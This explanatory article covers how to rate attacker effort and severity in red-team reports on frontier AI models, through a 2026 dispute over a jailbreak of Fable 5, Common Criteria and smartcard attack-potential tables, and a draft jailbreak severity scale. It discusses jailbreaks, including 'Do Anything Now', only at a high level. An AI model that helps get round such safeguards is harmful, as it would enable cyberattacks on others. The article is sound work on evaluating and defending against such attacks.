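# Rating attacker effort in red-team reports on frontier AI models

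## Why red-team results on AI models are hard to compare

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Companies sell the public access to these models, and some of the models' abilities, such as finding exploitable flaws in software, would help criminals and hostile states as much as legitimate users. Developers therefore add safeguards to stop the models from giving dangerous help. They train the models to refuse certain requests, and they use classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that scan conversations and block those that look harmful. Staff also monitor past use for signs of abuse and ban offending accounts.

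A jailbreak is a technique for getting past a model's safeguards. A narrow jailbreak unblocks one behaviour or a handful. A universal jailbreak works on most harmful requests in a domain such as cyberattack, but the threshold differs between studies. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, calls a technique universal if it works across many different requests, even in unrelated domains. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its models Fable 5 and Mythos 5 calls a technique universal if it unblocks most or all cyber tasks. The same technique could therefore count as universal in one document and not in the other.

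Red teaming is authorised testing in which people or programs play the attacker. Developers' own staff do it, as do outside firms, government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and members of the public competing for rewards. A red-team report sets out what the testers tried and how far they got, and its most important reader is someone who must decide whether the model is safe to release. That reader needs to know who could get through, how much time, skill and money they would need, and what they would end up with. Learning only that the safeguards can fail is of little help, since Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) concedes that it is probably impossible to make any model fully robust against jailbreaks. Anthropic's system card describes the company's testing in much these terms, as measuring "the effort, expertise, and attempt volume required" to draw dangerous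 cyber capabilities out of the model.

### The Fable 5 dispute

In June 2026 a disagreement over a single jailbreak took Fable 5 off the market for eighteen days. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June. Fable 5 shares its underlying model with Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of trusted organisations because it was good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Safeguards made Fable 5 fit for general release. Anthropic wrote in the system card that it did not think the safeguards were perfect, but expected that leading specialists attacking without a break would need several days to defeat them.

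Two days after the release, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told the US Treasury secretary that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak. Amazon is one of Anthropic's largest investors. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes what followed. On 12 June, officials demanded that Anthropic fix the jailbreak or withdraw the models within 90 minutes. Just after 5 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, imposing export controls that barred foreign nationals anywhere from using either model without the government's approval. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. The US government had never before limited the release of a frontier model. Lutnick's letter cited export-control law but gave no basis for the restrictions, according to NewsTimes' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic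 warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026).

Officials described a grave breach. At least five companies besides Amazon had called the administration, and sources told Axios that Amazon's report showed access to parts of the Mythos model that threatened national security (*How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable*, 2026). Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* goes further, citing administration officials, and reports that the workaround opened the stronger model's full cyber abilities. The National Security Agency also concluded that users could get around the guardrails, 张 reported in *白宫向Anthropic摊牌* for a Chinese financial news site. Some of the officials' anger was about Anthropic's conduct more than the technology. They thought the company had brushed the warning aside, which people close to it denied.

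Anthropic's account was almost entirely different. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published the same night, called the finding a narrow, potential jailbreak for which the government had supplied only verbal evidence. It said the demonstration Anthropic had reviewed found a few minor software flaws, all already known, and that other public models could find them without a jailbreak. On 30 June Anthropic added that, in tests, three less capable models, two of them from other developers, had identified the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit a flaw, and all eight other models Anthropic tried could produce the same demonstration.

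That last detail was missing from the 12 June statement, which mentioned only identifying flaws. The omission matters because people familiar with Amazon's concerns told Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* that the concerns centred on code of this kind. Anthropic also ran the comparison itself and had a great deal of money at stake in the result. Still, it named the models and gave the result for each, so anyone with Amazon's report could repeat the test. The officials quoted in the press offered nothing that an outsider could check in the same way.

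Outside experts mostly took Anthropic's side. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and read Amazon's report at Anthropic's request, told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter against the controls. This did not settle the dispute, partly because the two sides had no reviewer they both accepted. Axios reported that the administration was casting Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

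Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also stops more harmless requests, and the Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June without a finding on the point in dispute. Lutnick's announcement, quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, referred to an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk that they reach the wrong hands. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the original order had rested on the government's own evaluation of risk. When asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), another part of the Commerce Department, according to S&P Global (2026). Yet Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested both the old safeguards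 and the new ones and agree that they are extraordinarily strong. Both statements may be true, since a strong set of safeguards can have one gap that matters, but neither gives the size of that gap.

There was no agreed scale for measuring the severity of a jailbreak. Anthropic said that the industry had no consensus on how to describe severity objectively, and that governments had no standard for when to act. What counted as a jailbreak was also disputed. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* covers a separate claim, made shortly after the launch, which the company said was not a real jailbreak. On 26 June CNAS still described the severity of the Amazon finding as contested, and urged the government to set up a standing process for judging such reports. Accounts differ on what the government wanted. Herrera and Nolan relay a report of 18 June that the government and Anthropic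 were working on a joint framework for judging future jailbreaks, while 张 reports that officials were moving away that same day from defining severity jointly and towards leaving the whole problem to Anthropic. Anthropic has since published an early draft of a severity scale.

### Attacker effort, tester effort and severity

Part of the quarrel was about the word "simple". To reassure the government, Anthropic's officials said that the jailbreak was relatively simple and that other models could do the same work. An official worried about attackers could find its simplicity alarming, because many people can use a simple jailbreak. Both readings are reasonable, but they concern different quantities.

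Attacker effort is what a real attacker would need to succeed, and severity is how much harm a successful attack makes possible. Anthropic said the Amazon jailbreak took little effort and yielded little that wasn't freely available from other models. The administration argued that it yielded a lot. They disagreed about severity, so the dispute could not be settled by evidence that the technique was easy or that Fable 5's safeguards were generally hard to break.

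The third quantity, tester effort, is the effort the evaluators put in, whether or not they succeeded. Anthropic's account of Amazon's report gives no figure for it. In most published red-team results, however, tester effort is the most prominent number, and readers easily mistake it for attacker effort. The two can differ in either direction, since testers may have help that no criminal would get, or may lack the patience, tools or luck that a real attacker could have.

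Anthropic's system card for Fable 5 shows how mixed the figures are, even within one document about one launch:

| Tester | What Anthropic reports | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A few hours | Harmful answers to single questions |
| UK AISI, continuing | About two more days | Some steps of longer automated tasks, but no reliable completion |
| Public competition | About 100,000 attempts, or roughly 1,000 hours | Two jailbreaks, each for one task; none universal |
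| 10a Labs, an outside firm | About 20 hours on one task | No success |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Up to 400 turns of conversation per run | 5% of short tasks completed |

There is no way to convert between an hour of a government specialist's time, an hour of a competition entrant's time and a run of an automated attacker. The targets also differed, since entrants in the public competition attacked Opus 4.8, an older model that Anthropic had fitted with similar safeguards. The automated attacker's 5% is informative mainly because Anthropic ran the same attacker on other models, and it completed 57% of the tasks on Opus 4.8 with that model's usual safeguards. This is a fair comparison of two Anthropic models under one test, but it doesn't show how long a capable human would need.

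Comparisons between developers are harder still. According to CNAS, AISI found a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 within six hours. AISI needed a "few hours" for its first result on Fable 5, but that work produced answers to single questions rather than a universal jailbreak. The similar times therefore don't show that the two sets of safeguards are about equally strong. AISI itself cautioned against using its numbers to compare safeguards, though that is their most obvious use for someone deciding on a release. In the findings that Anthropic printed, the institute wrote that the time and effort were "not a measure of the relative robustness" of the safeguards, because the testing window was short and the team had to adapt its methods to a new kind of task.

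The hours a red team spends on a jailbreak may not reflect how hard it would be for an outsider to find or how much harm it could enable. Suppose two teams test the same model for help with dangerous biology. A university team spends 300 hours, mostly building test software, and reports one jailbreak. An outsider with ordinary computer skills could find it in an afternoon, and it yields only what a textbook contains. A contractor's team reports a different jailbreak after three hours, but the developer had given the contractor inside details of the classifiers and promised not to ban its accounts. An outsider without those advantages would need months of specialist work to find this jailbreak, which gives real help towards a weapon. Anyone who judges by the hours will wrongly think the university's jailbreak is harder to find, and still won't know which one is dangerous.

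### A method from product certification

Laboratories that test the security of chips, payment terminals and software have dealt with a version of this problem for decades. Many of them work under Common Criteria (ISO/IEC 15408), the international standard for evaluating the security of IT products. It measures the effort an attack needs as "attack potential", which evaluators calculate by adding points for factors such as time, skill, inside knowledge, access and equipment. The score is based on the attack rather than the laboratory's own effort, so a weakness that took evaluators months to find can still receive a low rating if an attacker would need little to use it. The score does not include severity. The certification body that issues the certificate also reviews the laboratory's work and settles disputed ratings, but there was no such body in the Fable 5 dispute.

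The same method would make red-team reports on AI models comparable only if two competent teams gave the same jailbreak roughly the same score, and if a score meant the same thing for different developers' models. There are reasons to doubt that it would. A smartcard changes little after the laboratory tests it, while a developer can retrain a classifier in two weeks, as Anthropic did in June. Attackers may also use AI themselves, which makes it harder to define what counts as skill. Even a good points table for effort would have addressed only half of the dispute between Anthropic and the government.

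## How Common Criteria computes attack potential

Before Common Criteria, European laboratories used *Information Technology Security Evaluation Criteria* (ITSEC, 1991) to grade a product's resistance to attack as basic, medium or high. These "strength of mechanisms" grades applied to each critical mechanism, meaning one whose failure would create a security weakness. A basic mechanism protected against accidents, though a knowledgeable attacker might defeat it. A medium one protected against attackers with limited opportunities or resources. For a high grade, it had to be evident that only attackers with a great deal of expertise, opportunity and resources could succeed, and that success was "beyond normal practicality".

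ITSEC used a separate scale, from E0 to E6, to rate the evaluators' confidence that a product worked as its maker claimed. A product received E0, meaning inadequate assurance, if the evaluators found a workable attack that contradicted its claimed strength and the weakness remained when the evaluation ended.

ITSEC itself gave no rule for combining expertise, opportunity and resources into one grade. It was also unclear how much of an attacker's time evaluators should count. Reid and Looi (2000), in *Making Sense of Smart Card Security Certifications*, point to guidance to measure the time an attacker needed to perform an attack, "not including study time". This works badly for smartcards, because an attacker may spend a long time taking one card apart to learn its design and then devise an attack that takes seconds on every other card of the same type. The card deserves only a basic grade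 if the first stage is excluded as study time, but might deserve a high one if that stage counts.

Reid and Looi trace the problem to ITSEC's origins in networked computer systems, where the equipment was expensive and a long attack risked discovery. A smartcard attacker, by contrast, can get several cards cheaply, work on them in private and accept destroying a few. Their survey of certificates for banking cards also showed that a grade can mean little without its scope. All five ITSEC certificates stated high strength, but two of the evaluations left out the chip itself, and two covered the product only up to chip testing, before any customer held a card.

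Common Criteria settled the argument about study time by counting both the time needed to find an attack and the time needed to carry it out.

### The general table

The current rules are in an annex to Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (2022), the handbook for evaluators. Evaluators score an attack on five factors and add up the points.

| Factor | Points for each level |
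|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 0 for up to a day; 1 for up to a week; 2 for up to two weeks; 4 for up to a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 as the limit rises month by month from two to six; 19 beyond that |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10; none: the attack is not exploitable |
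| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; multiple bespoke 9 |

Elapsed time runs from the first suspicion that a weakness may exist to the end of the attack. Expertise is general skill. A proficient person knows how this type of product behaves, while an expert also knows the underlying algorithms, hardware and attack techniques. Knowledge of the product is information specific to that product. The developer shares restricted information with outsiders under non-disclosure agreements, keeps sensitive information within certain teams, and limits critical information to a few individuals.

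Window of opportunity is the access an attacker needs. It is easy if the attack needs less than a day of access and fewer than ten samples of the product, and difficult if it needs at least a month of access or at least a hundred samples. Standard equipment is readily available, often as a download, and specialised equipment takes some effort to acquire. Bespoke equipment has to be specially made, is very expensive, or is so specialised that its suppliers control who gets it.

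Evaluators don't add points together within a factor. If an attack needs several kinds of skill, they score only the highest, unless it needs experts in strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation. When a case is near the boundary between two levels, they may choose a value in between. The factors can partly substitute for one another, since a more skilled attacker may need less time, or a good tool may make up for a lack of skill.

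The methodology describes attack potential as a function of expertise, resources and motivation, but motivation adds nothing to the score. A valuable target attracts more determined attackers, but evaluators can't easily turn that into a probability of attack or a number of points. Motivation matters earlier, when the developer decides how strong an attacker the product should withstand. The developer may aim for more resistance if an attacker has more to gain, and writes the chosen level into the security target, the document that sets out what the product claims to do.

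Common Criteria states that the values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for a particular technology. They are conventions for sorting attacks into bands, so a score of 20 does not mean an attack is twice as hard as one that scores 10.

Even the handbook's own example is hard to reproduce exactly. Users of an imaginary system log in with a number of four to six digits, without repeated digits or runs such as 7654. There are 5,040 four-digit numbers without repeated digits, and excluding the 14 runs leaves 5,026. The terminal locks after six wrong guesses but resets its count every five minutes, so an attacker can make five guesses every five minutes, or 60 an hour, without locking it. Finding the right number takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. A layman could do this with standard equipment and no inside knowledge, and the handbook scores the attack at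 1 point.

Under the handbook's table, an attack of 42 hours gets 1 point for time and the "easy" access it describes gets another, so the total should be 2 unless "easy" means unlimited. The handbook also describes the result as below Basic, although its table of bands puts everything from 0 to 9 in Basic. Either way, a product that falls to such an attack fails at every level. But even in this simple case, with every fact supplied, a careful reader can arrive at a different total from the handbook's.

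### The smartcard table

Smartcard evaluators don't use the general table. In *Rating Attack Potential for Smartcards*, Merle explains why on behalf of an industry group of chip makers, card vendors, software developers, laboratories, certification bodies and service providers. Researchers attack smartcards intensively, the state of the art moves extremely quickly, and a powerful attack need not be costly, yet products that claim the highest resistance must withstand all known attacks. The group wanted laboratories in different countries to reach comparable results, so it built its own table and tested it on a large set of standard attacks.

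The version below comes from ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), written for the European Union's certification scheme. Evaluators score each attack twice and add the results. The first score is for identification, in which someone devises the attack and shows that it works. The second is for exploitation, in which someone else repeats it on another card by following instructions. ENISA separates the scores because the people who rely on certificates need to know how much effort each stage takes.

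| Factor | Points for identification | Points for exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under an hour 0; under a day 1; under a week 2; under a month 3; over a month 5; over four months 6; not practical * | Under an hour 0; under a day 3; under a week 4; under a month 6; over a month 8; over four months 10; not practical * |
| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 2; expert 5; multiple experts 7 | Layman 0; proficient 2; expert 4; multiple experts 6 |
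| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 4; critical 6; critical+ 9; not practical * | Public 0; restricted 2; sensitive 3; critical 5; critical+ or not practical * |
| Access to the product | Under 10 samples 0; under 30 samples 1; under 100 samples 2; over 100 samples 3; not practical * | Under 10 samples 0; under 30 samples 2; under 100 samples 4; over 100 samples 6; not practical * |
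| Equipment | None 0; standard 1; specialised 3; bespoke 5; multiple bespoke 7 | None 0; standard 2; specialised 4; bespoke 6; multiple bespoke 8 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | Public or not required 0; restricted 2; sensitive 5; critical 9; not practical (known secrets only) * | Not applicable |

An asterisk means that the attack would be useless to an attacker, and the product then counts as highly resistant to it. A few special cases add points. For example, having to get through difficult packaging around the chip can add up to 2 points for identification and 4 for exploitation, if the vendor has claimed the packaging as part of the product.

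The last factor, open samples, has no equivalent in the general table. These are versions of a product, with some protections turned off or test functions turned on, that the developer lends to evaluators to speed up testing. The points reflect how hard it would be for a real attacker to get one.

Access to the product replaces the window of opportunity. ENISA assumes that attackers can obtain cards and study them for as long as they like, so the table is based on the number of cards instead of the risk of discovery. An attack is not practical if it needs more than a certain number of cards, which depends on *n*, the number the manufacturer expects to make. The limit for identification is 2,000 cards or *n*/(1 + (log *n*)²), whichever is lower. For exploitation, it is the lower of 500 cards and *n*/(1 + (log *n*)³). For a product run of 20,000, the limits are 1,025 and 248 cards.

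ENISA gives no such formula for time, because the relevant time limit depends on what the attacker is after. If each card holds only its own key and the issuer disables a card within days of a reported loss, an attack that takes a week is useless. If the cards contain a key for the whole system, an attack could be useful even after a year. When evaluators need a general figure, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the life of a generation of cards.

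The time in the table is the attacker's, not the evaluator's. An evaluator will rarely spend more than three months attacking a card, and must then estimate how long the easiest attack would take an attacker. The evaluator can assign the level for more than four months only by extrapolating from measurements, and ENISA does not accept intuition or a lucky success as grounds for it.

The smartcard group has revised the table over the years. According to Merle, the second version defined the two phases more clearly and added the open-sample factor and the levels for multiple experts and multiple bespoke tools. The current version gives 9 points for a critical open sample, up from 6 in the version Merle describes. The score a card needs for the highest rating has stayed at 31. ENISA's 2025 edition carried a notice that the European Commission had not yet adopted it, but the only changes it lists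 from the previous edition are clarifications about access to information and a new reference.

### Scoring the theft of a key

*Walking through the attack rating methodology to manage the trust* (Thiebeauld, 2015) scores an attack on a secure element, a chip designed to protect secrets such as payment keys. The attacker uses statistical analysis to extract a complete key for AES, a widely used encryption standard. Thiebeauld, the chief executive of the security company eShard, used the smartcard table of the time, and every value he needed is unchanged in the 2025 edition.

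| Factor | Identification | Points | Exploitation | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one month | 3 | Under one day | 3 |
| Expertise | Expert | 5 | Proficient | 2 |
| Knowledge of the product | Critical | 6 | Public | 0 |
| Access to the product | Under 10 samples | 0 | Under 10 samples | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 3 | Specialised | 4 |
| Sum | | 17 | | 9 |

The total is 26. A product needs at least 31 to be rated as resistant to attackers with high attack potential, so this one fails. Its score is in the moderate band, which means it resists attackers with moderate attack potential but no stronger ones.

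The margin depends heavily on individual judgements. The attack gets six of its 26 points because finding it required critical information about the chip. If public information were enough, the total would fall to 20 and the product would drop two bands, to basic. If repeating the attack took more than a month instead of less than a day, exploitation time would be worth 8 points instead of 3. The total would then be exactly 31, and the product would pass.

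The result also depends on the choice of table. Evaluators would not use the general table for a secure element, but if they did, and the whole attack took between two weeks and a month, they would give it 4 points for time, 6 for expertise, 11 for critical knowledge and 4 for specialised equipment. The total of 25, before any points for access, is enough for the product to pass at the highest level. The same attack would make the product fail under the other table, mostly because the general table gives much more weight to inside knowledge. Two AI developers with different but reasonable tables could disagree about a jailbreak in the same way.

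### From the score to the verdict

The easiest successful attack sets a product's rating, not an average of the scores. Evaluators list the possible attacks, test them where necessary, and separate the ones that succeeded from the ones that failed. They then compare every successful attack with the resistance the developer claimed, and the product fails if any of them scores too low.

Developers claim one of five levels, from AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. AVA stands for vulnerability assessment and VAN for vulnerability analysis. The scores correspond to the levels as follows.

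| Easiest successful attack, general table | Easiest successful attack, smartcard table | The product resists attackers with | AVA_VAN levels it can meet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–9 | 0–15 | No rating | None |
| 10–13 | 16–20 | Basic attack potential | 1 and 2 |
| 14–19 | 21–24 | Enhanced-basic | 1 to 3 |
| 20–24 | 25–30 | Moderate | 1 to 4 |
| 25 or more | 31 or more | High | 1 to 5 |

Common Criteria's general table uses band names to rate the attack, while the smartcard table uses them to rate the product's resistance. In the general handbook's example, a 21-point attack breaks a product that claims AVA_VAN.5. The handbook calls the attack high because it requires an attacker with high potential. The product therefore resists only moderate attackers and fails. In the smartcard table, Thiebeauld's 26 points correspond directly to moderate resistance. Applying a band name from one document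 to the other gives a rating that is off by one level.

The levels also determine how hard evaluators look for weaknesses. AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 demand the same resistance, but at the first level evaluators only search public sources for known weaknesses, while at the second they also analyse the product themselves. At AVA_VAN.3 they study the design documents in a more focused way, and at the top two levels they examine all of them according to a plan. The depth of the search matters because evaluators may not find the easiest successful attack. Scoring weaknesses one at a time can also mislead, since one weakness may make another easier to exploit. The handbook warns that several weaknesses that each look hard to exploit may together justify a lower rating.

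A product can pass with known weaknesses if exploiting them would take more attack potential than the claimed level covers. These are called residual vulnerabilities, and the developer need not fix them. Evaluators don't have to search for them either. *Scheme Note 22* (2020), from the Swedish certification body CSEC, requires evaluators to report only those in the next band up, since they would typically not notice anything harder to exploit. In an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation, which covers basic attackers, they report weaknesses that an enhanced-basic attacker could exploit and can leave out those that require a moderate attacker.

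A rule like this would have changed the argument over Fable 5, because under Common Criteria a product doesn't fail just because an attack exists. Anthropic would have had to claim a level of resistance in advance, and US officials would have had to show that the jailbreak scored below it. Anthropic's forecast that leading specialists would need several days came closest to such a claim, but it covered only time and skill.

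European Union law uses these levels to define the two assurance levels of its Common Criteria scheme, the EUCC. Under Article 4 of Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482, a "substantial" certificate corresponds to AVA_VAN.1 or AVA_VAN.2, and a "high" certificate to AVA_VAN.3, AVA_VAN.4 or AVA_VAN.5. A "high" certificate therefore doesn't require resistance to attackers with high attack potential. A smartcard whose easiest successful attack scores 21 points resists only enhanced-basic attackers, but it meets AVA_VAN.3, which is enough for a "high" certificate. Thiebeauld's secure element, which failed at AVA_VAN.5, could also qualify if its maker claimed AVA_VAN.4 instead and it met the scheme's other requirements. A buyer who wants to know which attackers a product can withstand needs to check its AVA_VAN level.

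## Finding an attack, repeating it, and what it yields

Smartcard evaluators score the effort of identifying an attack separately from the effort of exploiting it, then add the two scores. They separate them because working out an attack for the first time can take a very different amount of effort from repeating it once the instructions are online. A bank that issues smartcards has to plan for both.

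### The rules for smartcards

Under ENISA's rules, identification includes building any equipment the attack needs, and a partial success isn't enough. If an experiment reveals a few bytes of a secret key, evaluators have to consider how an attacker would get the rest, perhaps by running more experiments or trying every remaining combination. They needn't carry out every step, as long as an attacker clearly could.

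Identification produces a script, a step-by-step description of the attack. ENISA assumes that a different attacker then follows the script on another copy of the product, often with less time, skill and inside knowledge. For example, some attacks make a chip malfunction by disturbing it at an exact moment and place. Finding the right moment may require reverse-engineering the chip, but the script includes it, so the next attacker only has to measure time.

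ENISA describes this as a worst case, because it assumes that the first attacker shares everything. Criminals who attack cards for profit may not want to help their rivals. Evaluators often estimate the exploitation score rather than repeat the attack. They have to justify the estimate in their report, and the developer can challenge it before the certification body makes a final decision.

Exploitation generally scores no points if identification has exposed a master key that every copy of the product shares, since the script can include the key. Thiebeauld's attack on a secure element scored 17 points for identification and 9 for exploitation. If the key he described had been the same in every chip of that type, exploitation would have scored 0, and the total would have fallen from 26 to 17, lowering the product's rating from moderate to basic.

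Another rule covers evaluators who invent a type of attack that also works on other products. The time and skill that went into the invention count only until a date that the certification body sets. After that, evaluators score only the work of applying the attack to the product they are evaluating. A card can therefore get a lower score in a later evaluation even though the card has not changed.

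### Applying the rules to jailbreaks

Some jailbreaks fit the idea of a script almost perfectly. CNAS gives the example of "Do Anything Now", a passage from the early days of ChatGPT that users could add to almost any request to get an answer the model would otherwise refuse to give. Once someone had written the passage, anyone could copy it without knowing why it worked.

A universal jailbreak of this kind is similar to a shared master key, so under ENISA's rule it would score no points for exploitation. The difference is that a developer can often change the safeguards, as Anthropic did when it retrained its classifier. A jailbreak's exploitation score is therefore valid only for the safeguards in place on the day of the test. If the developer changes them, an attacker may have to go back to identification.

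Repeating an attack is also less clearly defined for an AI model than for a smartcard, where it means attacking another card. Millions of people may use the same model, so repeating a jailbreak could mean sending the same request from another account or using the technique on a different request. A narrow jailbreak might be very easy to repeat from another account but useless for any other request, so testers need to state which kind of repetition they scored.

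ENISA's rule on partial success would help with results like AISI's on Fable 5, where testers completed only some steps of the longer automated tasks. Before scoring such an attack as successful, evaluators who follow the rule would have to explain how an attacker could realistically complete the remaining steps.

The cut-off date would matter a great deal for jailbreaks, because testers reuse and adapt known methods. If a team breaks a new model with a method that has been public for a year, a reader can learn nothing about the model's safety from how many months the inventor spent on the method. But someone has to decide when a method counts as known, which certification bodies do for smartcards and no one does for jailbreaks.

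### One total or two scores

Suppose an expert with an ordinary computer spends three weeks finding a jailbreak prompt that anyone can then paste into a conversation. A second jailbreak takes a moderately skilled person a few hours to find, but it requires steering a long conversation by hand, so each repetition also takes someone of similar skill a few hours. Neither needs inside knowledge or many accounts, and the smartcard table gives both the same total.

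| | Reusable prompt | Conversation steered by hand |
|---|---|---|
| Identification | Time 3, expertise 5, equipment 1: **9** | Time 1, expertise 2, equipment 1: **4** |
| Exploitation | Time 0, expertise 0, equipment 2: **2** | Time 3, expertise 2, equipment 2: **7** |
| Total | **11** | **11** |

While both jailbreaks are still unknown, the conversation is the greater worry because far more people could find it. If both become public, the prompt is much worse. The two totals wouldn't help a developer decide which one to fix first, but the separate scores of "9 and 2" and "4 and 7" would help a good deal.

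The difference grows with the number of people who use the attack. If someone spends 200 hours finding a prompt and 1,000 people each take a minute to copy it, the search averages 12 minutes per user. For a jailbreak that spreads widely, each attacker's share of the identification effort is almost zero, so nearly all of the effort per attacker is exploitation.

ENISA adds the scores because both phases together make up the complete attack. This is fair before anyone has found the attack, when the first attacker has to complete both phases, and it remains fair if the attack's inventor keeps it secret. A certificate also needs a single pass mark. With two scores, someone would still have to decide whether a product that is hard to attack the first time but easy to attack again is better than one with the opposite profile.

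The total also partly reflects how easy an attack is to repeat. On the smartcard table, more than four months of work earns 6 points in identification but 10 in exploitation, so an attack scores much lower if it is easy to repeat. A jailbreak that takes several experts more than four months to find, using public information, an ordinary computer and a few accounts, scores 14 points for identification. If a layman can repeat it in seconds on an ordinary computer, exploitation adds only 2. The total of 16 is just enough for the lowest passing band and 15 points short of the highest.

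That result is sensible for smartcards, but for jailbreaks it would put nearly every reusable prompt at or near the bottom of the scale, whether it took an afternoon or half a year to find. A developer whose model withstood experts for months would get little credit. Lowering the pass marks would give the developer more credit, but a single total still wouldn't show how easily others could repeat the attack.

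Reporting both scores avoids this and adds little work, since smartcard evaluators already calculate both before adding them. It may be easier for jailbreaks than for cards, because a laboratory that has found a jailbreak can give the instructions to someone who had no part in the work and time how long that person takes. The laboratory would then have a measurement instead of an estimate, although it would need to keep the instructions secure.

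Most published figures for jailbreaks cover only the effort of finding one. For example, the research organisation FAR.AI set out to measure what an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak four leading models reliably. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it reports that Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were each jailbroken for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the attempts. Those prices are useful to someone worried about new attacks, but they don't show what a second attacker would pay to repeat an attack using the first attacker's instructions.

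### Anthropic's draft severity scale

Even two good effort scores would not measure what an attacker gains from a jailbreak. In July 2026, soon after the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic published an early draft of a scale meant to measure this as well. It had started the work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners in Project Glasswing, which gives selected organisations access to Anthropic's strongest models for defensive security work. Anthropic says a shared standard would help developers prioritise findings and describe risks to governments consistently.

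The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (none, or "informational"), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below it. The level depends on scores on four axes.

| Axis | Question | Scores low if | Scores high if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far does the jailbreak take attackers beyond the tools they already have? | Existing tools can do the same | It produces expert-level work or greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if misused |
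| Breadth | How many different attack tasks does the technique work on? | It works on a single vulnerability | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill does it take to turn the technique into a working attack? | It needs skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | How easily could an attacker obtain the technique? | It takes months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it confidential | It is public, or so easy to find that it might as well be |

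Capability gain comes first and is scored from 0 to 4. If a jailbreak scores 0, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known the technique is. The score also depends on the quality of the output. If a jailbroken model produces a long list of supposed software flaws and only an expert can tell which are real, the score is lower because the attacker still has to supply the expertise.

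In the draft, capability gain concerns skill in cyberattack, specifically whether the output would help experts or only novices, while ease of weaponization concerns skill in using language models. A jailbreak can require a very good prompter and still produce work that would impress a professional hacker, or the reverse.

If the scoring continues, the four scores add up to a provisional level, which reviewers may raise but not lower. Anthropic gives three example reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software; the developer has no quick way to block the jailbreak; or the jailbreak becomes much worse when combined with other known ones.

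Adding scores makes sense here because each step on the scale stands for a multiple, so adding points amounts to multiplying the quantities behind them, and people often think of risk as harm multiplied by likelihood. However, a score of zero does not bring the total to zero, as multiplying by zero would. The stop at zero capability gain fixes this, since a jailbreak that gives attackers nothing new should not be rated as serious just because it is easy to find.

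The rule against lowering a level keeps a developer from arguing down an embarrassing rating, but only after the first scores are in. Before then, a developer that wants a low rating can argue for a 0 on capability gain, which makes the other three axes irrelevant. Most disputes would therefore be about the first capability gain score.

### The Log4Shell example

Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a critical flaw in widely used logging software that became public in December 2021. It imagines three cases in which someone jailbreaks a model and the model identifies the flaw. Two are set in December 2021 and assume that no other tool or model could find it, and these jailbreaks get more severe ratings than the third.

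In the remaining case, set today, the flaw is famous and every security scanner detects it, so the capability gain is 0 and the jailbreak is CJS-0. The model does essentially the same thing in all three cases, but the rating changes because attackers' other tools have improved.

The example also shows why reviewers need discretion. A technique that worked only on Log4Shell would score 0 for breadth, even in 2021, when the flaw threatened a huge number of systems. A rating based on the sum alone might be too low, and Anthropic's first reason for raising a level covers such findings.

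Measuring a jailbreak against existing tools is reasonable, because it does little harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. Anthropic applies the same principle to Fable 5's safeguards, which are meant to stop the model from finding flaws that other widely available models can't find. If many models can find a flaw, Anthropic would rather let Fable 5 find it too, so that defenders can fix it.

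But the principle makes each rating depend on the date and on what the rater counts as an existing tool. An earlier outline of the scale, reproduced in Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, counted other, weaker AI models. The rating can depend on whether these include models that attackers must first jailbreak. If someone can jailbreak a rival model for $300, an attacker gains little from a Fable 5 jailbreak that offers the same help, and a rater could fairly score it at 0. But then one developer's poor safeguards would make jailbreaks of other developers' models look less severe.

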